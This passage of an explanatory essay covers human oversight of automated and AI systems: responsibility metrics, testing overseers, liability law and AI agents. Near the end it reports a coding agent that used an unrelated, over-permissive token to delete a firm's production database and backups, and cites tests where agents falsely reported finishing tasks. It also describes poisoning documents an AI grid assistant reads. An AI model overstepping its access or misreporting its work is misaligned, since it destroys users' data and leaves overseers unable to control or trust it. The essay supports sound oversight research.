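Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, recommend a similar restraint for power grids and other critical infrastructure. In what they call "bounded deployment", an AI system has narrow permissions and is isolated from other systems, its actions can be reversed, and a person must approve at certain points. But an AI system with read-only access can still influence what operators do. In their hypothetical example, an attacker corrupts the documents that an AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe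 switching action, and a grid operator who is short of time may accept it.

### What each level controls

Slow levels control targets and permissions, while fast levels control what happens between updates. The slow level has most of the control when little can go wrong between updates. The conveyor motor goes ten seconds between updates, but in normal operation it spends nearly all of that time at the speed set by the planning program. In Spain, by contrast, the collapse took 27 seconds, and a gas plant that needed 90 minutes to start could not help.

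A slow level can also lose contact with a fast one, which then keeps operating on its last setting. This helped in the AWS outage, because virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy while the programs that managed them failed. The link from Spain to France also kept operating on its last setting, which had become harmful. Whoever chooses a set-point therefore also chooses what the machine will do if nobody can change it later.

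People can keep some control over the interval by restricting in advance what the fast level may do, as brokers do with trading limits. After its outage, AWS said it would cap how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads requests across machines, could remove when health tests failed. A faulty test can still remove healthy machines within seconds, but the cap leaves enough running to give engineers time to find the fault.

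## Measuring how much control a person has

The working test for functional control gives a yes or no for one outcome at a time. A firm that wants to know whether an overseer makes a difference needs a measure that covers many decisions or every route to an action. The firm can calculate a figure from records, work out from the system's design who can do what, or test the overseer directly.

### The entropy measure

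Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before it happens, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. An action that a person takes nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because an observer who always guessed "yes" would usually be right. If p(x) is the probability of each possible action x, then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used entropy to work out a person's share in a decision. They compared the uncertainty about the person's action, H(X), with the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the machine's output, H(X|Y):

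share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the person's action X and the machine's output Y. Two of the later papers on the measure misprint the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the machine's output once the person's action is known.

A share of 0 means that the machine's output fully determines what the person does, and a share of 1 means that the output doesn't help predict it. Suppose a program recommends refusing half of all loan applications, and a loan officer overrules one in ten of its approvals and one in ten of its refusals. H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits, so the officer's share is 47%, even though the officer overrules only 10% of the recommendations.

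Douer and Meyer call a person's contribution to an outcome "causal responsibility", which is distinct from duty or legal liability. They calculated it for an ideal weapon system operator who perfectly combines their own evidence with a machine's. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's causal responsibility fell below 20%, even though the operator made every final decision.

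The calculation ignores time, so, as Douer and Meyer point out, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can get the same score. An operator with two seconds to veto an attack may score as highly as one who can take all day to approve it while the machine waits. The measure therefore cannot be used to test the claim that control goes to the fastest component.

### A false alarm in a dairy

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. Each of its 30 milk containers has a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

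The sensors send about 3,900 true alerts for each false one, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time. The operators, who help refill the containers, estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether one was empty. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Checking inside takes 15 minutes, and if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

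Suppose an alert arrives, but the operator thinks the container still holds milk. The probability that it is empty is

(0.99975 × 0.1) / (0.99975 × 0.1 + 0.00025 × 0.9) ≈ 0.998

Checking has an expected cost of about 748 shekels and flushing about 11, so the operator should follow the alert despite the doubt. Checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a false alert were above 750/(750 + 5,040), or 13%. The operator's memory would have to be right about 99.8% of the time for a doubt to raise the chance that far. An operator who minimises costs therefore always follows the alert. The sensor then fully determines the operator's action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's share are both zero.

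Douer and colleagues asked five members of staff to judge an imaginary operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. A real control-room operator thought the imaginary operator bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the imaginary operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed with the supervisor. In another story, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check, and three of the five held the operator responsible for the delay. The answers, which Douer and colleagues describe as anecdotal, suggest that an operator may be blamed both for obeying an alert and for stopping to check one.

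However, the managers had a point about the ruined milk. In that story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. The calculation includes only two options, flushing or going to look, but the operator could also have called the supervisor. By the same figures, an operator in doubt should be willing to spend up to about 11 shekels on a reliable answer, and a quick call might well cost less. An operator who made such calls would sometimes not follow the alerts and would have a share above zero.

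The zero is also an average over all alerts, so it cannot show who contributed what to a single accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore proposed two scores for single events: how much of the evidence came from the person, and how reasonable the person's action was given all the evidence. In their example, the chance of a real problem was 72% based on the machine's warning alone, 1% based on the person's own observation, and 8% based on both. The person dismissed the warning, but the warning turned out to be right. The person still scored 100% for reasonableness, because a real problem was unlikely given all the evidence, and 79% for evidence.

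The reasonableness score is e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's, so it depends on the unit of value. A dairy operator who goes to check after a doubt gives up about 737 shekels on average. The score for that choice is practically zero if value is measured in shekels, but 48% if it is measured in thousands of shekels. An investigator would have to justify the unit before using the score to blame anyone.

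### Predicted, measured and perceived shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure in a laboratory. Sixty students in Tel Aviv acted as factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting items by their length. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

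Half of the students did a hard version of the task, in which the lengths overlapped a lot, and half did an easier one. Every student worked with a weak machine, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. They judged 100 items with each machine, the first 50 mainly for practice, and then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Perceived contribution (1–7) |
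|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The three columns rank the conditions in the same order, so the students had a fair idea of when they contributed more. But those with the hard task and the strong machine took almost four times the share an ideal inspector would have taken. With the machine's help, they scored 2.0 at separating good items from defective ones, lower than the 2.3 the machine scored by itself. Douer and Meyer concluded that these students overestimated their ability.

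A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated that condition and found a share of 43%. It also tested an equally capable machine that was set to put much more weight on avoiding missed defects, and so gave a red light to 65% of good items. The students relied on this machine far less, and their share was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%. A person may therefore have a large share because the machine is set up wrongly for the job, even if it can detect more than the person.

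### Independence is not good judgement

The students with the hard task and the strong machine had a large share partly because they rejected good advice. A person can get a high score without using any judgement at all. Suppose a machine says yes in 90% of cases, and a distracted reviewer departs from its answer at random in 5% of cases. The reviewer then says yes in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of cases, so

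H(X|Y) ≈ 0.286 bits

H(X) ≈ 0.584 bits

share ≈ 0.286 / 0.584 ≈ 0.49

By this measure, the reviewer contributes about half of the decision, even though the reviewer's departures from the machine's output add nothing useful. If the machine is right 95% of the time, these departures lower the accuracy of the final decisions to 90.5%. The measure counts any variation that the machine's output does not explain as the person's contribution, including accidental clicks.

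A reviewer who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would score zero, because an observer could predict every action from the machine's output. The measure also cannot distinguish a reviewer who rejects the 30 bad proposals in 1,000 from one who rejects 30 at random. If the machine's output is always "approve this", it explains none of the variation in either reviewer's answers, and both score 100%. An operator who would refuse a dangerous plan but never receives one gets no score, because H(X) is zero and the formula divides by it.

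Information measures have a similar weakness when used to judge authorship. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examines a score that estimates a person's contribution to an AI-assisted text from how much their input helps a language model predict it. The same articles could average 85% or 15% human, depending on whether the evaluator saw the full prompt or only what the user had typed. Estimates of an overseer's share can be wrong in the same way. If a reviewer copies objections from a second program that isn't in the record, the measure credits them to the reviewer.

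The entropy measure is still useful as a warning. If the share is near zero over thousands of varied cases, the person's decisions can almost always be predicted from the machine's output, and the employer should ask why. If the share is high, the employer also needs to check whether the person was right to depart from the predicted decisions.

### The smallest sets of people who can make something happen

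A different approach starts from the system's design instead of a record of decisions. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) do this in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a paper from the Chinese security company Havenlon. They look for the smallest sets of parties that can cause one particular action, such as a specific payment. They list every route by which the action could happen and note who controls each necessary step. They count parties under common control as one and discard any set that contains a smaller sufficient set.

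The list has to include people who can update, disable or bypass part of the system. Someone who can install new software on the warehouse's controller belongs on the list of those who can switch off the compressors, even if they have never visited the warehouse.

Suppose a firm's system releases a payment when two approvers, Ana and Ben, have both agreed to it. Carla, the administrator, has no right to approve payments, but she can reset passwords. There are four routes:

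| Route | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben both approve | Ana, Ben |
| Ana approves, and Carla resets Ben's password and approves in his name | Ana, Carla |
| Ben approves, and Carla resets Ana's password and approves in her name | Ben, Carla |
| Carla resets both passwords and approves in both names | Carla |

Carla can act alone, so neither {Ana, Carla} nor {Ben, Carla} is a smallest set. The smallest sets are {Ana, Ben} and {Carla}. The firm's rules require two people for every payment, but Carla, who has no formal authority, can make one alone.

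The sets also show who can prevent a payment. Ana can block the ordinary route but not Carla's, so she has no complete veto. If the firm's bank had to confirm each payment through a channel that Carla could not influence, the smallest sets would be {Ana, Ben, bank} and {Carla, bank}. The bank would then have a complete veto, because it would be in every set. If a password reset instead required a second administrator, Dev, the smallest sets would be {Ana, Ben} and {Carla, Dev}, and no one could make a payment alone or block every payment.

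Wu and colleagues describe a similar case in which any two of three approvers can authorise a payment. If one party controls the recovery of all three accounts, that party can authorise a payment alone. They also analyse their company's own protocol, in which the ordinary route needs five separately controlled parties, but a route that involves replacing a security certificate needs only three. Emergency and maintenance routes therefore deserve particular attention, as they often exist to bypass the normal checks.

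A party can be in a smallest set without making a real decision. Wu and colleagues give the example of a secure signing device that accepts any request with the right credentials, all of which the client supplies. Nothing can be signed without the device, but the client can always get a signature from it. Ben is in much the same position if he approves whatever Ana sends. To find such cases, Wu and colleagues ask whether another party can change a safeguard's rule, supply everything the safeguard accepts, disable it, or bypass it.

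The result is complete only if the list of routes is complete. A forgotten maintenance password could add a set that nobody has considered, and Wu and colleagues say they cannot rule out a bypass in deployed versions of their system. Their method also doesn't account for time. If Carla needs an hour to reset the passwords and the payment is due in five minutes, she can make the payment in principle but not before the deadline.

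### Testing the overseer directly

A firm can plant errors to test whether an overseer recognises problems, and run drills to test whether they can act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats both abilities as necessary for intervening. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which concerns the European Union's AI Act, contrasts such tests with checklists. An auditor using a checklist can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether people use it well takes time and expertise in running experiments.

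**Planted errors.** The tester mixes known-bad proposals with ordinary ones, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counts how many the reviewer refuses. A safeguard, such as a block on the payment after the approval screen, must keep a planted error from doing harm if the reviewer approves it. The tester also has to count refusals of good proposals, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error. The share of bad proposals refused minus the share of good ones refused is 1 for a perfect reviewer and averages 0 for one who refuses at random, two reviewers the entropy measure could not distinguish.

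A test with only a few planted errors proves little. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 might still miss up to 14% of errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss. Planting that many in a short time could make the reviewer unusually alert. The errors should also resemble those the machine really makes, including ones that affect the reviewer's evidence. In the warehouse, a tester could freeze the displayed temperature at −20 °C while watching the true temperature on a separate thermometer. Even a diligent operator will fail this test without another source of information. The remedy is to add a second thermometer's reading to the operator's screen rather than reprimand the operator.

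*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases known to be wrong in overseers' training. The test needs different cases, or it will only measure how well overseers remember the ones from training.

In a timed stop drill, the tester creates a harmless fault without warning and measures how long the machine takes to stop. The clock should start when the fault begins, not when someone notices the alarm. For the warehouse, drills would replace the estimates behind the 31-minute response with measurements, which the firm could compare with the commit point. Repeating the drills on different shifts would show the spread of times as well as the average. The tester should also check that the machine stays stopped, because the Lion Air captain could stop MCAS, but it started again five seconds later.

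The drill should continue after the machine stops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. If nobody on the warehouse's night shift can run the compressors by hand, the operator has good reason to hesitate before pressing the stop button.

**Outcomes with and without the person.** A firm can randomly assign cases to the machine alone or to the machine with a reviewer, and compare the results. Suppose the machine alone makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and the reviewer reduces this to 150. The reviewer might have corrected 50 errors and changed nothing else, or corrected 120 and introduced 70 new ones. The net benefit is the same, but the reviewer changed 50 outcomes in the first scenario and 190 in the second. The firm therefore needs to record the machine's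 original answers as well as the final results.

This comparison needs many cases if the important errors are rare. A machine that makes one disastrous error in 10,000 cases would make only about three in 30,000, too few to show reliably whether a reviewer helps. Planting errors can provide enough of them to test the reviewer. The comparison may also miss a reviewer's past influence, for example if developers have already changed the program to avoid plans that the reviewer used to refuse.

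*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their mental workload is and whether the system recovers. It adds that if an AI agent asks for approval after taking an irreversible action, the request is only a notification. A drill in which a person tries to stop the agent would expose this, because even an instant refusal would come too late.

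### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy measure | How much do the person's actions vary independently of the machine's output? | A record of many decisions under stable conditions |
| Smallest sufficient sets | Who is able to make this action happen? | A complete list of routes, including updates and repairs |
| Planted errors | Does the person recognise and refuse a bad proposal? | Realistic errors that cannot do harm |
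| Timed stop drills | Can the person stop the machine in time and manage without it? | Unannounced faults and a known commit point |
| Outcomes with and without the person | Does the person make the results better? | Many cases with known right answers |

Planted errors and stop drills come closest to the working test for functional control, because they change what the machine does and show whether anyone corrects it in time. They cover only the people and faults the tester thinks to include, so it makes sense to work out the smallest sets first. In the payment example, the sets would show that the firm needs to watch Carla as well as the two approvers. A forged invoice sent through Ana's account would then show whether Ben checks what he approves. If he never does, Ana can in practice make payments alone, even though the system requires them both.

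## Responsibility and law when authority and control differ

If Ben approves a forged invoice because he approves everything Ana sends him, the firm's records will still show that he agreed to the payment. Legal responsibility often depends on who had the right to decide. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command both "directly responsible" for an aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that courts have consistently upheld this, although autopilots now do most of the flying.

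The person with the right to make a decision does not always pay compensation when it causes harm. Employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes at work, and manufacturers for defective products. A revised EU directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. But dismissal, prosecution and public blame still tend to fall on an individual, who may have had little power to change the outcome.

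### Moral crumple zones

Elish, an anthropologist, argued that the operator of an automated system can become a moral crumple zone. Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash and so protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator nearest to an accident absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish also described these operators as "liability sponges".

Certification can shift blame to the pilot without anyone intending it. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so investigators can find fault only with the pilot.

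One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Misleading instruments made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and one report mentioned only at the end that the control room's design made it hard to tell what was happening.

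Elish does not expect every accident to turn operators into a crumple zone that takes the blame for the system's failure. Operators are more at risk just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard of these accidents, months of inquiry had traced them to the software, and the press blamed the computer.

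Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, sees a similar problem in public administration, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). Civil servants may have to answer for AI-assisted decisions that they lacked the time or understanding to influence. Fink says this sets them up for failure.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a harder test of Elish's idea. One of Uber's self-driving test cars, a Volvo, killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road at night. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic brakes, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

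According to the NTSB's final report (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before braking because Uber had programmed a delay to avoid needless emergency stops. The driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive.

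In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with the woman's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver could have braked and had several seconds to do so, which meets the working test for functional control. The people at Uber who disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and programmed the delay also meet it. Elish's concept explains how blame became concentrated on one of several parties with control, but it does not make the driver blameless. It better fits the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them, and the imaginary operator in the dairy study, whom managers blamed for obeying a false alert that the operator had little reason to doubt.

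### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked what would make it fair to hold a person responsible for an autonomous system. They built on the idea of "meaningful human control", which came from debates about autonomous weapons, and proposed two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
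- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands, both technically and morally, what it can do and what effects it may have.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a mercury thermometer, whose column rises and falls with temperature but not with humidity. The manager of the frozen-food warehouse wants it kept cold so that the food is safe to eat. The controller tracks that reason if it cools the warehouse whenever the food needs it. Once its thermometer sticks at −20 °C, the controller no longer tracks that reason, even though its program is working as written. Tracing fails if nobody who designed or runs the plant understands that the controller relies on a single thermometer.

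Neither condition requires a person to act quickly. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the relevant reasons changed, and a designer can decide that years in advance. The person who understands the system may also be a designer who is absent when it acts. The F-16's ground-collision system takes over faster than a pilot could, but its engineers designed it to save the pilot's life and planned carefully for when it should and should not intervene. MCAS left the 737 MAX's pilots several seconds between activations, but it responded to a false sensor reading, and the Lion Air pilots had never heard of it.

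Critics say that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the context in which people use a system, and gives designers little concrete guidance. One difficulty is deciding whose reasons a system should track. A lender wants to avoid losses and an applicant wants a fair assessment, but a program can reduce the lender's losses while assessing the applicant unfairly. A system that learns from data may also behave in ways that even its programmer cannot predict, so perhaps nobody can understand it well enough for tracing. Even a designer who understands a fault may have left the company and be unable to correct it.

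Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the idea more practical. They ask designers to specify the situations in which a system can operate and those in which it ought to. They also want explicit links between a machine's actions and people who know they are responsible for them. In their hypothetical example, a hiring system scores video interviews from candidates' faces, words and voices, then gives the employer a list of those who passed. The employer makes the final decision but doesn't understand the scores, because the system doesn't explain them.

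The two conditions help explain what went wrong in a system, but they do not specify how much understanding or responsiveness is enough, so courts have to set the threshold.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered who makes the decision when a lender relies on a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the case after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, which it called a trade secret. It also said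 that the lenders made the decisions.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A German court asked whether the score itself could be such a decision. The CJEU checked three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its wording and preamble cover any act that significantly affects a person. The CJEU held that this includes the calculation of a credit score.
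2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.
3. **It must have a significant effect.** The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision because lenders relied heavily on it and it played a "determining role" in whether people got credit. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation, and the lender would usually be unable to give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

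This reasoning resembles the working test for functional control. A different score would usually have changed the lender's answer, and the lender seldom corrected the score. The lender's formal right to decide did not protect SCHUFA. Such scoring is now prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

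The ruling does not specify how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. A legal commentary published by Mondaq notes this uncertainty and adds that a decision is not automated if a person is relevantly involved in making it. As with other approvals, counting refusals is not enough to determine whether a decision is automated.

Regulators, courts and lawmakers have tried to distinguish real human involvement from rubber-stamping. European data protection regulators said in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that people at Uber had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely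 automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it.

The CJEU returned to explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

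### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR protects people from some automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the developer, may build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out.

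Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. For a loan officer who oversees a credit-scoring system, it might mean the following:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories, and notice a sudden rise in refusals |
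| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Remember that a precise-looking score can be wrong |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 80% means the chance of repayment or the applicant's rank among others |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a loan despite a low score |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Suspend scoring so that applications wait for a person instead of ending in refusal |

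Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. Separate confirmation matters because two reviewers who rely on each other may together check less than one would alone. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

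Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require them to catch a given share of errors or spend a minimum time on each review. On automation bias, clause 4(b) requires only awareness, which does not reliably prevent it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

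Fink organises these requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, so formal authority is only one part of effective oversight. Fink also argues that people are poor at checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected a hearing. A loan officer may be unable to tell that a score is statistically wrong, but can listen to an applicant who explains that an unpaid bill belonged to someone else.

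A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that Article 14 assumes "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers, and that oversight could become a formality. That is a danger if providers only have to supply a screen, a manual and a stop button. But the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 gives regulators a basis for demanding more, such as tests with planted errors.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but days earlier an amending regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring system from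 2026 without ever having to meet Article 14.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technical standard meant to turn Article 14 into specific requirements was still a working draft in early 2026. The survey also shows that the legal duties that apply to an AI agent depend on what people use it for. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that writes and runs code mainly falls under other rules, such as those on transparency, so Article 14 would not normally apply to a coding agent's permission requests.

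### Rules for autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. The US government says that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that this judgement includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander can exercise it by restricting an attack to a set area and period. If a weapon cannot stay within the limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or request further input from an operator.

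Like Article 14, the directive requires clear ways to switch functions on and off and screens that trained operators can understand. It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defences against fast or massed attacks are exempt from that review if an operator supervises them and can intervene. The exemption reflects the problem Patriot crews faced with incoming missiles.

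Human judgement in this sense is compatible with a machine that controls the last few seconds, if people have chosen suitable limits. The word "appropriate" is the weakness, because the directive gives no test for deciding when a commander knew too little about the target area or an operator had too little time to intervene. The person whose order led to the F/A-18 shooting, for example, did not intend to fire.

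Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade without producing binding rules. A group of government experts has worked on a draft text, but governments disagree about whether the result should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted making it so. One draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but governments could still argue over what is appropriate.

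### The case for formal authority without constant control

It can make sense to hold someone responsible for a machine they do not control from moment to moment, partly because somebody must answer for the harm. *Better together*, an analysis of fairness in the AI Act, describes this as one of the main arguments for human oversight, which the law assigns to a person because an AI system has no legal liability. An injured party then knows whom to complain to, without first having to work out which program or sensor determined the outcome.

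The other reason is that responsibility can motivate people to design a system well. Suppose that a stuck thermometer would spoil $500,000 of stock about once every 100 years, an average loss of $5,000 a year, and that a second thermometer would prevent this for $2,000 a year. A warehouse firm that bears the whole loss has good reason to install the second thermometer, even if nobody at the firm touches the compressors at night.

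Now suppose that the firm hires a contractor to run the night shift, and the contract makes the contractor liable for 80% of any spoiled stock. The firm's own expected loss falls to $1,000 a year, less than the price of the thermometer. The contractor expects to lose $4,000 a year but has no right to alter the plant. Unless the two renegotiate, nobody installs the thermometer. In general, a firm gains from a precaution only if

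s × p × L > c

where s is the firm's share of the loss, p the yearly chance of the accident, L the total loss, and c the yearly cost of a precaution that prevents it. A moral crumple zone lowers s for the party that designs the system, so it can make accidents more likely as well as being unfair to the operator.

The case for formal authority is strongest when the responsible party can change the design, the staffing or the limits. Britain's regulators followed this principle when they fined Citigroup's London subsidiary for weak trading controls. A US rule applies the same principle by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify its controls each year. Such duties give people a reason to inspect a system, but do not ensure that they check the parts that are faulty. Knight's chief executive signed the certificate a few months before the firm's router failed.

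Several firms may also share control over the design. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the "many hands" problem. One company may develop an AI model, another may build an agent with it, and a third may deploy the agent. The AI Act divides duties among them, but each may lack information that the others have, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring providers to disclose more does not fully solve this. If the third company is liable for the agent's mistakes, it has a reason to demand test results and a working stop control before buying. It still cannot retrain the model, so its liability will improve the model only if the developer shares the cost of failures or risks losing customers over them.

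## AI agents that act faster and know more than their overseers

A company liable for an AI agent's mistakes has good reason to oversee it, but most oversight methods assume that a person can step in at identifiable moments. Suppose an agent sorts, answers and forwards dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. Few of these actions matter much by themselves, and a researcher who checked every one would save little time by using the agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that a stream of low-stakes "micro-actions" can add up to severe harm without a clear point of decision.

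Agents also write much of the account that people use to judge them. A coding agent usually finishes with a summary of its work, and a busy user may read nothing else. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Natalie Shapira and others in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed they had not.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that many car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data those firms depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

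The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it allowed every other operation too. The agent sent one command, which deleted the live data and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds.

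Railway's API required no confirmation for the deletion, so Crane had no chance to refuse it. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes but could not reverse the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while the firms' customers were already arriving to collect cars.

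Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. By then Railway had recovered the data from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap remained, but Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data back. The gap was probably in the old backup Crane had used in the meantime. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when The Deep Dive published its report.

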